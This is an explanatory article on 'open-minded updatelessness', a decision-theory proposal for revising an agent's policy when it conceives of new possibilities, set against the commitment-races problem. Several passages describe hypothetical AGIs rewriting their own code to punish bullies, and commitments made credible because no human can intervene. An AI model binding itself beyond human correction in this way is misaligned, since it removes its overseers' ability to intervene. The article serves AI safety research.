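# Open-minded updatelessness: revising an agent's commitments when it discovers new possibilities

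## Why early commitments are a problem for updateless agents

Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. It concerns agents that settle on a plan before they have thought of everything relevant to it. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, made the proposal in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They argue that when such an agent thinks of a new possibility that would have led it to a different plan, it should plan again from the beliefs it ought to have started with.

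The question is pressing for updateless agents because they may have a motive to commit to their plans very early.

### Planning from the prior

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking its observations into account. A policy specifies an action for each situation the agent might meet. An updateful agent revises its probabilities using everything it has observed and takes whichever action then looks best. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior and follows it even after observations that would make some other action look better.

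The two differ in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A stranger explains the rules and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, she works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, perhaps by running a copy of its decision procedure. If it would have, she gives it $1,000.

When the coin lands heads, an updateful agent keeps its money, since it now knows that it can't get the $1,000. But if the stranger had asked before the toss whether it would like to bind itself to paying, it would have agreed, because a payer expects ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450 and a refuser expects nothing. The agent's earlier and later selves disagree because its probabilities have changed, though its goals have not. An updateless agent pays without needing a contract, because it still judges the choice by the even odds it gave before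 the toss. With these sums, paying is the better policy even if the stranger's copy of the agent is imperfect, as long as she predicts the agent correctly more than 55 per cent of the time.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how well things go conditional on the agent's taking them. In their usual forms, both refuse to pay. Either becomes updateless when the agent applies it to whole policies, judged from the prior. Macé and colleagues therefore distinguish updatelessness, which they treat as a mode of planning, from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which is one specific theory that plans in that mode. They rely here on Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* pictured the options as a cube whose axes are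 whether the agent identifies with its algorithm or with a physical object, whether it reasons causally or evidentially, and whether it is updateless or updateful. Macé and colleagues' points about missing possibilities therefore apply to every theory that plans from a prior, including UDT.

In the same exchange Abram Demski, also of MIRI, raised a basic difficulty for UDT, which is deciding what prior the agent should use. The problem doesn't arise in counterfactual mugging, because the coin is fair and the rules are known. Outside such thought experiments, an agent builds up its beliefs gradually, and when it fixes its prior determines what its policy can cover. Macé and colleagues call the point from whose perspective the agent decides to be updateless "time 0". Delaying time 0 until the agent has learned a great deal seems sensible.

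### The race to commit first

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) explains why an agent might not wait. It considers what Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, because yielding is its best option once a threat is in place. Concern for reputation usually restrains both behaviors. For example, a child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying. But this restraint fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little.

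Two updateless agents play Chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver's best reply is to swerve. Similarly, when two agents divide a pie, the first to make a demand it cannot retract leaves the other to choose between the remainder and a fight.

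In *The Commitment Races problem*, which agent commits "first" depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, not on clock time, because a consequentialist gives in to whatever commitments it knows of when it chooses. If an agent can work out just by thinking that its opponent has already committed, it is in the second driver's position, even if the two have never met. Thinking about the opponent is therefore risky, so the agent has a motive to commit before doing much of it. Kokotajlo grants that the agent also has a motive to learn more before doing anything drastic, but he claims that the motive to commit early pulls the moment of commitment much earlier than would otherwise be best. The agents would do better as a group if they all waited and learned, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

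Going updateless is an unusually large step in this race because it settles an agent's response to every threat and offer that its prior contains, whereas throwing out a steering wheel settles one action in one game. For this reason, Kokotajlo compares it to "making a bunch of commitments all at once". Macé and colleagues argue that early artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with roughly the full range of human abilities, may come under pressure to become updateless as soon as they can, because agents that others know to be updateless have an advantage over updateful ones.

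Early commitments do damage when two parties make them without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are respectable accounts of a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

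Fairness standards can differ a good deal. Suppose A and B can each gain at most 10. B can get 10 as long as A gets no more than 5, and each further unit for A reduces B's gain by 2. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If B has committed to the Nash solution and A to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B demands 10 and A demands about 6.7, and each demand counts as bullying by the other agent's standard. Each agent then carries out the punishment it adopted to deter bullies. In Kokotajlo's story, the two meet many years after committing and end up in all-out war.

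Kokotajlo considers the objection that agents clever enough to do this would see the disaster coming. He replies that the race makes them commit when they are not yet clever enough, "at least not in all the relevant ways". Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, but he argues that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AGI could alter its code. He was tentative about all this, and wrote that he was not certain the problem was a big one. He also recalled that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he was later glad he had been unable to commit to anything.

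Researchers still considered the problem unsolved several years later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes commitment races among the dangers of giving AI agents the power to bind themselves. It adds that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which is a reason to hand decisions over to machines. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that there is no real hurry, because an agent can decline to examine its opponent until it has carefully chosen a moderate demand of its own. Within four days the writer had found a possibly fatal flaw. A careful agent does better still if it makes an exception and yields to opponents who bound themselves rigidly before they could have known about the exception. But if careful agents make that exception, agents again benefit from binding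 themselves rashly.

In April 2026, Anthony DiGiovanni described two AIs in CLR's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, with a delay before either can verify what the other has done. An escape clause might not help, because each AI may leave it out if it expects the other to see the clause and exploit it by demanding more. The agenda looks for ways to make such clashes less harmful, and describes the broader dynamics of commitment races as hard to intervene on reliably. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* followed two months later. In that model, each AI chooses when to commit and what to find out about the other beforehand, and their commitments are not guaranteed to be compatible.

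Forbidding early commitments would also be a problem, because an agent that waits for full knowledge before it plans gives up the gains that made updatelessness appealing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty, despite the common view that people should put off lasting agreements until they know much more. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, since the promise to pay is attractive only to someone who has not yet seen how the coin landed.

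### Possibilities missing from the prior

Updatelessness does not end the race, even though an agent that already follows its best policy might seem to have nothing further to bind. Kokotajlo said in a comment under *Open-minded updatelessness* that he wrote the 2019 post after realising this. Real agents do not see all the logical consequences of what they know, and they have to build up their hypotheses over time. If an agent hurries to fix its prior, the prior will lack some of those hypotheses.

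Macé and colleagues call this condition unawareness, and it differs from thinking something unlikely. Their example is a board game player who does not know a crucial rule and discovers it midgame. A chess novice who has never heard of capturing en passant has no opinion about how likely the move is. If an agent gives a possibility a one in a thousand chance, it gives that possibility a little weight when choosing its policy, and the policy can include a response to it. A possibility the agent has never conceived of has no influence on that choice, and the policy includes no response prepared for it.

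In bargaining, an agent might not have considered a notion of fairness that the other side holds. An AGI that has thought only of the Nash solution may commit to punishing anyone who asks for more than that, without realizing that a counterpart could sincerely regard a different division as fair. Besides incomplete lists of hypotheses, the authors worry about early priors that rest on bad principles, but they mostly leave that problem aside.

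An agent might try to learn about the new possibility as it learns about anything else, using conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning. When the agent learns that E is true, its new probability for a hypothesis H becomes P(H and E) / P(E), where P gives its old probabilities. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, an article in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, illustrates the rule with a friend, Jan, who might be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. If you give these probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then learn that Jan is not a conservative, you divide the first two by 0.8, which gives 0.625 for liberal and 0.375 for centrist.

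Now suppose that you come across the idea of a libertarian, who fits none of the three labels. Conditionalization only redistributes probability among the possibilities already on the list, and those already add up to 1. A commenter under *Open-minded updatelessness* made the general point that if an agent is certain of "X or Y" and then conceives of a third possibility Z that excludes both, conditionalization keeps it certain of "X or Y", so Z gets a probability of zero. No observation to which the agent gave a positive probability can lower that certainty. The agent has to assign new probabilities over a longer list, and the article in *Episteme* concludes that this step is much less constrained than the agent's response to evidence.

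Another commenter, Dagon, suggested that an agent who knows its model is imperfect should be somewhat conservative. The authors agreed that an agent should give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis that everything specific it has thought of is wrong, and that this could prevent some bad commitments. But a catch-all does not describe what an unforeseen opponent would do, so it offers little guidance on how to respond to one. Once the agent conceives of a specific kind of opponent, it still has to decide how probable it should have considered that kind, and whether to base its plan on the new assessment or the old one.

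The second of these decisions hardly arises for an updateful agent, since it always acts on its latest probabilities. An updateless agent deliberately acts on its prior instead, which earns it $450 in expectation in counterfactual mugging. This helps the agent when the prior covers the situation, but when the prior left out the opponent it now faces, it is bound by what *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) calls a past self's "uninformed precommitments". Macé and colleagues asked whether an agent in that position should keep to the policy it chose at time 0 or choose again, and if it chooses again, which probabilities it should use.

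## The authors' proposal: revise the prior when new possibilities come to mind

### Closed-minded updatelessness

The simplest answer is for the agent to ignore any growth in its awareness and stay committed to the policy it already has. Macé and colleagues call such an agent closed-mindedly updateless. It is dynamically consistent, meaning that it never abandons an earlier plan, so its earlier and later selves can't work against each other as an updateful agent's do in counterfactual mugging.

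The authors nonetheless think closed-mindedness is clearly undesirable when the prior leaves out something important. An updateless agent in counterfactual mugging considers both heads and tails before it decides to pay, but an agent can't consider a possibility that has never occurred to it.

Closed-mindedness can also leave an agent with no instructions. Suppose a chess novice plans to castle on her tenth move, then learns that castling would be illegal because her king has already moved. The authors give this problem little weight, because an agent could have a fallback. It could become open-minded whenever its plan turns out to be impossible, or it could follow the possible policy closest to the original. But such a fallback doesn't help an agent whose plan is still possible but has turned out to be foolish.

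### Open-minded priors and the ex-ante optimal rule

In the authors' proposal, an agent has open-minded priors if, whenever it becomes aware of new possibilities, it adopts a new prior over everything it is now aware of. This is the prior that the agent now judges it should have had at time 0, not the result of conditionalizing the old one.

Ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (EA-OMU) adds the rule that, each time its awareness grows, the agent adopts open-minded priors and starts following the available policy that looks best according to those priors. A policy is available if it matches what the agent has done so far. A driver who has thrown her steering wheel out of the window may decide that she should have kept it, but she now has to follow the best policy that begins with throwing it away.

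Under EA-OMU, an agent that gets a new idea from an observation keeps the idea but doesn't count the observation as evidence for it. The agent works out what probability it should have given the idea before it observed anything, and uses that probability to evaluate policies.

In the discussion under the post, Macé and colleagues defended this as a sensible kind of deference. An agent that goes updateless knows it hasn't thought of everything, so it defers to a later version of itself that has thought of more. They also saw a practical benefit in commitment races, where an agent may stick with a "dumb" prior because it believes further thought is dangerous. EA-OMU lets the agent keep thinking of possibilities, because it follows the commitment its better-informed self would have made at the outset.

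### Alice and the predictor

The authors illustrate the rule with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first. It works out exactly how Alice would respond to each of its options and picks the one that is best for itself. Alice sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. Her payoff when both swerve doesn't matter here, because she always does best to dare if the predictor swerves.

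An updateful Alice who sees the predictor dare will swerve, because −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees this and dares, so she ends up with −1. An updateless Alice compares whole policies. She multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability under a given policy and adds up the results:

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) u(o)

Here σ is the policy, o is an outcome, u(o) is its value to Alice, and p(σ → o) is the probability of that outcome if she adopts σ. How this probability is defined depends on her decision theory. In evidential decision theory, it is the probability of o conditional on her following σ. In functional decision theory, a relative of UDT, it is the probability of o on the supposition that her decision procedure outputs σ. Under both theories, Alice's best policy is to always dare. The predictor foresees that she will dare and swerves to avoid a crash, so she gets 0.

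This works only if the predictor responds to her policy. The authors therefore add a "crazy" predictor, which dares whatever Alice's policy is. The label covers predictors that dare by mistake or because they wrongly expect Alice to swerve, and also rational ones with unusual preferences. The authors concede that such a predictor may be quite unlikely in this game, but they use it to represent bargainers who have committed to unfamiliar ideas of fairness.

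Suppose first that Alice knows about both types and gives the crazy one a prior probability of p. If she always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so her expected payoff is −10p. If she instead swerves whenever the predictor dares, she gets −1 against the crazy type and also against the normal type, which foresees that she will swerve and therefore dares. Her expected payoff is then −1, so this policy is better than always daring when p is greater than 1/10.

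Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare in every case and is certain that the predictor will swerve, but it dares. The authors assume that this makes her think of the crazy type, though they note that she might also have wondered whether her senses were deceiving her.

Alice's awareness can now change during the game, so a full description of her position must include what she has thought of as well as what she has seen. She has three possible histories. At h₁ she has seen the predictor swerve and knows only of the normal type. At h₂ she has seen it dare and knows only of the normal type. At h₃ she has seen it dare and knows of both types. She never has to move at h₂, because seeing the predictor dare makes her aware of the other type and so puts her at h₃, though h₂ is part of the game as she first pictured it. The authors do not give a fully rigorous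 version of EA-OMU, but they borrow this way of representing the game from Heifetz and colleagues, whose 2013 formalism covers games in which players' awareness can differ and grow.

A policy now consists of three actions, one for each history. Alice's original plan is ddd (dare at all three), and the alternative is dds (dare at the first two and swerve at h₃). She has not yet moved when she reaches h₃, so both policies are still available. She compares them using the prior she should have had at time 0, and the calculation is the same as when she knew about both types from the start.

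| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value if p = 1/2 | Expected value if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ddd (dare at h₃) | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| dds (swerve at h₃) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice decides that she should have given the crazy type a probability of 1/2, she swerves. A closed-minded Alice would dare, which by the revised prior costs her 5 in expectation instead of 1. (Alice's willingness to swerve also gives a normal predictor a reason to dare, which is the source of the main objection to the rule.)

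If she sets p at 0.05, she dares, as a closed-minded Alice would, and crashes. A normal predictor would have foreseen ddd and swerved, so one that dared must be crazy. An updateful Alice would swerve at any value of p, because once she has seen the predictor dare, she only compares −10 for crashing with −1 for swerving. The EA-OMU Alice accepts the crash for the same reason that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging. Her policy does badly in the situation she is in, but it would have given her 0 instead of −1 in the 95 per cent of cases where the predictor is normal.

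### Where the new prior comes from

Alice's decision depends only on whether p is above or below 1/10, and EA-OMU does not specify what p should be. Macé and colleagues assume that the agent already has a theory of how to set priors. They like the idea of an agent that has general principles for assigning a prior to any list of possibilities and reapplies them whenever the list grows.

One such principle is indifference, which gives every possibility on the list equal probability. With two types of predictor, p is 1/2. The authors call this example unrealistic, and the answer also depends on how Alice draws up the list. If she distinguishes ten kinds of normal predictor and one crazy kind, p is 1/11. Always daring is then worth about −0.91, so she dares. The authors' slightly more realistic suggestion is that Alice should think about where predictors come from. An evolutionary process might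 have given some of them a taste for crashing, and she can work out p from how probable she considered such processes beforehand. The authors also mention giving more weight to simpler or more natural hypotheses. They admit that such principles will often take too much computation to apply, but think they might be a useful starting point. A commenter under Macé and colleagues' post doubted even that, and thought research should tackle the problem of priors first because so much depends on it.

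The term "open-minded" comes from Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), who proposed an "open-minded Bayesianism" in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. They wanted to explain how evidence a scientist already has can support a theory she thinks of later. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. Even in a careless kitchen the chance of that is only 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, and it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated.

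In Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal, the inspector starts by reserving an unspecified amount of probability for a catch-all hypothesis. When she thinks of contamination, she takes it out of the catch-all, retroactively gives it a prior, and updates on the evidence she already has. If she gives all three explanations equal priors, contamination ends up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

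An EA-OMU agent also assigns a prior retroactively, but it then uses that prior to choose a policy, without first updating on the evidence. The difference wouldn't matter for the inspector. Whether the dishes are infected doesn't depend on how she would react to a positive test, so the best policy judged in advance is to act as the evidence suggests. The difference matters for Alice because the predictor's move depends on her policy.

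Assigning priors with hindsight is risky, however. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) proved in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that agents following Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules may never settle on the right predictions if false hypotheses keep arriving, even after someone has proposed the true one. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and people keep proposing hypotheses on which the next toss is certain to be tails. If the agent gives each new hypothesis a little more than a tenth of its belief, its probability for tails will repeatedly rise above the correct 1/10. Hypotheses that people devise after seeing the data are especially troublesome because they can fit it perfectly. After a typical run of ten tosses, a hypothesis tailored to that exact run needs a prior of only about 1 in 200 to end up with more than a tenth of the agent's belief. The result concerns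 beliefs, not policies, but an EA-OMU agent also has to decide how much weight to give ideas that its observations have suggested.

### Keeping the old ratios

Wenmackers and Romeijn's inspector keeps the relative probabilities of her old hypotheses when she adds the new one. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø named this rule reverse Bayesianism. In the earlier example of Jan's politics, you had reached probabilities of 0.625 for liberal and 0.375 for centrist, a ratio of 5 to 3, when you came across the idea of a libertarian. If you give "libertarian" 0.2, you must divide the remaining 0.8 in the same ratio, which makes 0.5 for liberal and 0.3 for centrist.

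The rule gives no reason to assign "libertarian" 0.2 rather than 0.02. In Alice's case, any value of p satisfies the rule, because she began with only one type of predictor in mind and so has no ratio to preserve.

Philosophers have also questioned whether the old ratios should always stay the same. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who thinks the foreign film showing at a cinema is twice as likely to be German as French. If she realises that it might be a drama, when she had considered only thrillers and comedies, she seems to have no reason to change the ratio. But if it occurs to her that the cinema's owner might be a devotee of French film, she may well have a reason to change it. They conclude that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, and propose a restricted version that preserves the ratio between two old propositions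 only when the new possibility has no evidential bearing on their relative probability.

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, used a pair of cases to argue that no restriction will work. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each, so you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then you realize there might be another tenant. Unrestricted reverse Bayesianism requires "Bob" and "a tenant" to stay equally probable, which leaves the other tenant with a probability of zero. The restricted rule requires only that Bob and the landlord stay equally probable, so you can give each of the three people a probability of one third.

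In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, so the lion also gets 0.5. Then you discover that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. This case has the same formal structure as the flat case, so the restricted rule requires heads and the lion to remain equally probable. Heads must then fall below 0.5 as soon as Stonehenge gets any probability, which is absurd for a fair coin.

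The two cases are formally alike but call for different answers, so the old probabilities alone can't determine the new ones. Mahtani thinks a good account must also consider how the agent was already disposed to treat propositions it had not yet thought of. Richard Pettigrew wrote in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that epistemologists had no satisfactory account of this. More recently, Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responded to Mahtani's cases with a two-stage account in which the agent first revises what it is aware of and then extends its beliefs to cover it. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues instead that orthodox Bayesianism can handle awareness growth without amendment.

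Macé and colleagues accept that reverse Bayesianism can't serve as a general rule. They would also like agents to revise their priors when they discover better principles for setting them. They think this could be especially important for logical priors, the probabilities an agent gives to mathematical and logical claims before it has worked them out. Their definitions don't yet cover this kind of discovery, and they are not sure that suitable principles exist.

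### An earlier theory of reconstructed priors

The idea of acting on a prior worked out after the fact predates the 2023 post. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Eve values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any given piece leaves her better off, whatever she does about the others. So she takes every piece and ends up with −9.

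Eve would have avoided this if she could have bound herself in advance to stop after, say, a hundred pieces. Some philosophers concluded that standard decision theory is not at fault and that Eve merely lacks the ability to bind herself. Meacham disagreed. Under his cohesive decision theory, she wouldn't need that ability, because an agent does whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do, judged by its initial probabilities.

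He considered several meanings of "initial". An agent's literal first beliefs seemed an arbitrary choice. He found "ur-priors" more attractive, meaning the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence, and he also mentioned the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. He also responded to the objection that people should act on what they believe now. He replied that the objection begs the question if it assumes that acting reasonably just means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs.

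Meacham's article does not discuss awareness growth. When a commenter pointed out the resemblance, Macé or a coauthor suggested that an agent's ur-priors could be the priors it should have had if it had been more aware. The ur-priors would then change whenever the agent thought of something new, and cohesive decision theory would work much like EA-OMU.

### When an open-minded agent might close its mind

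An agent that follows EA-OMU now might still decide to stop, and bind itself to its current policy from then on. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do this only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- Open-mindedness takes more computation than keeping to a fixed policy.
- The agent believes that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse.
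- Others treat it differently depending on whether it is open- or closed-minded. A fixed policy may be easier for other agents to simulate, for example, which would make it a more effective commitment.

The third condition seems likely to hold in a commitment race, where agents commit in order to influence one another. The authors did not work out when any of these considerations would be strong enough to justify the change. That would require modeling what an agent expects to believe after thinking of things it can't yet describe, which their framework doesn't allow.

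They wrote in 2023 that they might take up the question in another post, but do not appear to have published one. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed two research agendas on its website, one on the personas of AI models and the other DiGiovanni's agenda on safe Pareto improvements.

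## The objection that opponents can exploit a revisable commitment

Macé and colleagues identified the main weakness of their own proposal. Under EA-OMU, seeing the predictor dare makes Alice think of crazy predictors, and if she decides that she should have considered them fairly likely, she swerves. A normal predictor can foresee this. It would have swerved if she had been certain to dare, but now it does better by daring.

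### What the normal predictor gains

The authors call this awareness-growth exploitation. An agent is exploitable, in their definition, if its way of choosing policies allows both of the following for some prior and some type of opponent:

- The opponent's best policy increases the agent's awareness.
- Against that type of opponent, the policies that the agent now considers best give it strictly less expected utility than the ones it considered best before its awareness grew. The agent evaluates both from its new state of awareness.

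Suppose Alice decides that p, the prior probability of the crazy type, should have been 1/2. The first condition holds because a normal predictor's best response to her new policy is to dare, and seeing it dare makes her think of the crazy type. The second holds because her new policy gives her −1 against a normal predictor, while her old policy of always daring would have given her 0. She can't get that 0 once the predictor has dared, but it still counts in favor of the old policy because a normal predictor that expected her to dare would have swerved.

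Revising leaves the agent 1 worse off against a normal predictor but 9 better off against a crazy one, so she gains 4 on average if the probability p of a crazy predictor is 1/2. She gains on average whenever p is above 1/10, so she is exploitable in the same cases where she thinks revising is worthwhile.

### Refusing to be exploited

A closed-minded Alice can't be exploited in this way, but she ignores every new idea. One proposed compromise is unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU). The agent revises as it would under EA-OMU unless this would make it exploitable. In that case, it may follow only policies that it found acceptable before its awareness grew. Wenmackers and Romeijn's food inspector could still revise her plans when she thinks of contaminated test strips, because the dishes don't respond to what she plans to do.

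In Chicken, UE-OMU requires Alice to keep daring. This protects her payoff of 0 against normal predictors, which have no reason to dare if they know she won't yield. But crazy predictors dare anyway, and she crashes into them even though she now believes she should have planned to swerve. This can happen because meeting a crazy predictor is enough to make her aware that the type exists.

UE-OMU also takes no account of the odds. If p is 0.99, always daring is worth −9.9 and swerving is worth −1, but the rule still forbids swerving because a normal predictor could exploit it. Macé and colleagues conclude that UE-OMU "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation". They prefer EA-OMU and accept that an agent following it will sometimes lose to an opponent that manipulates its awareness.

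No rule can guarantee both ex-ante optimality and freedom from exploitation in every problem where awareness can grow. These two goals conflict when an opponent can benefit by revealing something that changes the agent's mind, and the change is best on average across all the opponents the agent might have met even though it hurts the agent against this one. The case for EA-OMU therefore depends on how well the agent estimates that average.

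### Whether a revocable commitment gives up value

Dagon argued in a comment on the post that, in the usual version of Chicken, an agent loses value by having any way to revoke its commitment. Suppose Alice is almost sure she is committing first against a rational opponent. She commits to daring and expects the opponent to swerve. If she can back down, the opponent can commit as well, and she will then have to swerve. She would have done better if her commitment had been firm and the opponent had known that it was.

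Macé and colleagues replied that expected value should be judged by the prior Alice should have had, and that she gives up none because swerving was the better plan under that prior. They granted that she may lose something to exploiters. Dagon answered that this reply makes sense only if some opponents are irrational, which is a big change to the game. In Dagon's view, if Alice has doubts about her opponents, she should include those doubts in her prior from the start and then decide whether to commit, with no need for a special rule about revision.

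The authors replied that their crazy type includes rational opponents, and that a decision theory should handle irrational ones in any case. Including doubts from the start through a catch-all hypothesis only postpones the question. Alice might assign a probability of 5 per cent to all the kinds of opponent she hasn't imagined, then think of the crazy type and decide that it alone deserved 50 per cent.

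Dagon also appealed to conservation of expected evidence, the principle that an agent can't expect new evidence to move its probabilities in a particular direction. If it did expect this, it should have moved them already. The authors saw no violation, because Alice can't expect her probability for crazy predictors to rise if she has never conceived of them. She may know that she will think of new possibilities, but this gives her no reason to expect them to favor one policy over another.

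Dagon's final complaint was that the argument left out the actual proportion of crazy opponents, which matters a great deal. If only 2 per cent of predictors are crazy but Alice settles on a prior of 1/2, she swerves and loses 1 every time, when she would lose only 0.2 on average by always daring. EA-OMU makes her policy optimal by her revised prior, but it can't make that prior accurate. Closed-mindedness carries the opposite risk. If 20 per cent of predictors are crazy and Alice never takes them into account, she loses 2 on average when she could have lost 1 by swerving.

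Dagon added that a crazy opponent is equivalent to a normal one that committed first. In the model, chance determines the predictor's type before the game starts. But if opponents can become the crazy type by binding themselves, the number of crazy opponents will depend partly on how agents like Alice treat them.

### Racing to shape what others think of

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2019 post described commitment races, developed this worry in the same discussion. Suppose every agent reconstructs its prior whenever it learns of a strategy it hadn't considered, then follows the policy that looks best from that prior. An agent can then influence the others by committing to something they didn't expect. They will add that possibility to their priors, perhaps with substantial probability, and may conclude that they should have planned to give in to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to make strange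 commitments before the others do, which Kokotajlo called "literally the commitment races problem".

Kokotajlo allowed that an agent's reconstructed prior might be harder to influence than its ordinary beliefs. Seeing behavior that its prior already covers gives an updateless agent no reason to change its plan. Only something new to the agent can do that. He thought this might solve part of the problem, but wanted to see how much.

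The authors did not see why this kind of exploitation was objectionable. If Alice had known about both types from the start and given each a probability of 1/2, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited that too. She is no worse off than she would have been with full awareness.

Kokotajlo asked how this was any better than ordinary exploitability, in which someone threatens you because they have discovered that you give in to threats. You might have wanted to give in if you had known from the start that the threat was coming, but he didn't think that helped much. The authors replied that they meant an Alice who knows from the start that crazy opponents are possible, not one who knows that her opponent will dare. They asked him whether an agent should refuse to swerve no matter how likely it thought crazy opponents were. If not, they didn't see why swerving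 would be a problem only when the agent learned late that such opponents were possible.

This is a good defense of EA-OMU against closed-mindedness, but it doesn't show that EA-OMU slows the race. If agents are known to yield to new kinds of commitment, more opponents will bind themselves in new ways. This raises the actual probability of meeting an opponent that won't back down, which gives agents more reason to yield. Full awareness wouldn't stop this either.

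The authors also argued that, unlike updating on evidence, revising a prior gives opponents an incentive only to make the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know at the outset.

### Deliberate threats

Kokotajlo's example of a threat is a good test of that argument. In it, an opponent recognizes an EA-OMU agent and threatens it, expecting that the agent will "cave" once its awareness grows. If the agent had already considered threats of this kind, its awareness doesn't grow and it keeps to its policy, which may well be to refuse. To make the agent's awareness grow, the opponent needs a threat that the agent hasn't conceived of.

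Suppose the agent discovers that an opponent might threaten it. The agent would lose c by giving in and L if the threat were carried out. Let p now be the prior probability it should have given to opponents that make the threat and carry it out whatever the agent's policy is. The other opponents are calculating and make the threat only if they foresee that the agent will give in. If the agent's policy is to give in, it loses c against both kinds. If its policy is to refuse, it loses L against the first kind and nothing against the second, so its expected loss is pL. The agent should therefore give in only if c is less than pL.

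If the harm is 10, a calculating opponent can extract up to 5 when p is 1/2, but only up to 0.5 when p is 0.05. An updateful agent that believes the threat will give up as much as 10 in either case. EA-OMU offers some protection because the agent doesn't treat the threat as evidence that the opponent would carry it out.

This answer is weaker when the opponent can choose which possibilities to reveal. A threatener will draw attention to opponents that never back down, but not to the many kinds that only pretend they won't. For example, if Alice treats every type of opponent she knows of as equally likely, she swerves when she knows of one normal type and one crazy type, but would dare if she knew of ten normal types and one crazy type. She would have wanted to know about all eleven, but hearing about the crazy one first moves her away from the policy she would follow if she knew everything.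 The answer relies on comparing an ignorant agent with a fully aware one, and an agent facing a selective opponent may be neither.

Randomizing might make exploitation less profitable. In a later discussion of updatelessness, a commenter suggested that an agent whose opponent has committed to driving straight should also go straight just often enough to make the opponent regret committing. Suppose the predictor's payoffs mirror Alice's, and it can foresee her odds but not the result of her randomizing. If she responds to daring by daring slightly more than one time in ten, a normal predictor expects slightly worse than −10 × 1/10 = −1 from daring, so it swerves and takes −1. Alice then gets 0 against normal predictors and about −1.9 against crazy ones. If p is 1/2, she averages about −0.95, slightly better than the −1 she gets by always swerving, and the normal predictor can no longer exploit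 her. But if p is above about 0.53, always swerving is better and the conflict returns.

### Logical reasoning

Kokotajlo also doubted that an agent could reconstruct a suitable prior. The procedure seems to require the agent to set aside everything it has learned by observation while keeping what it has learned by reasoning, and he wasn't sure that the two kinds of learning are so distinct. Even if they are, he thought the race would reappear in the reasoning, since an agent can work out what its opponent has committed to just by thinking.

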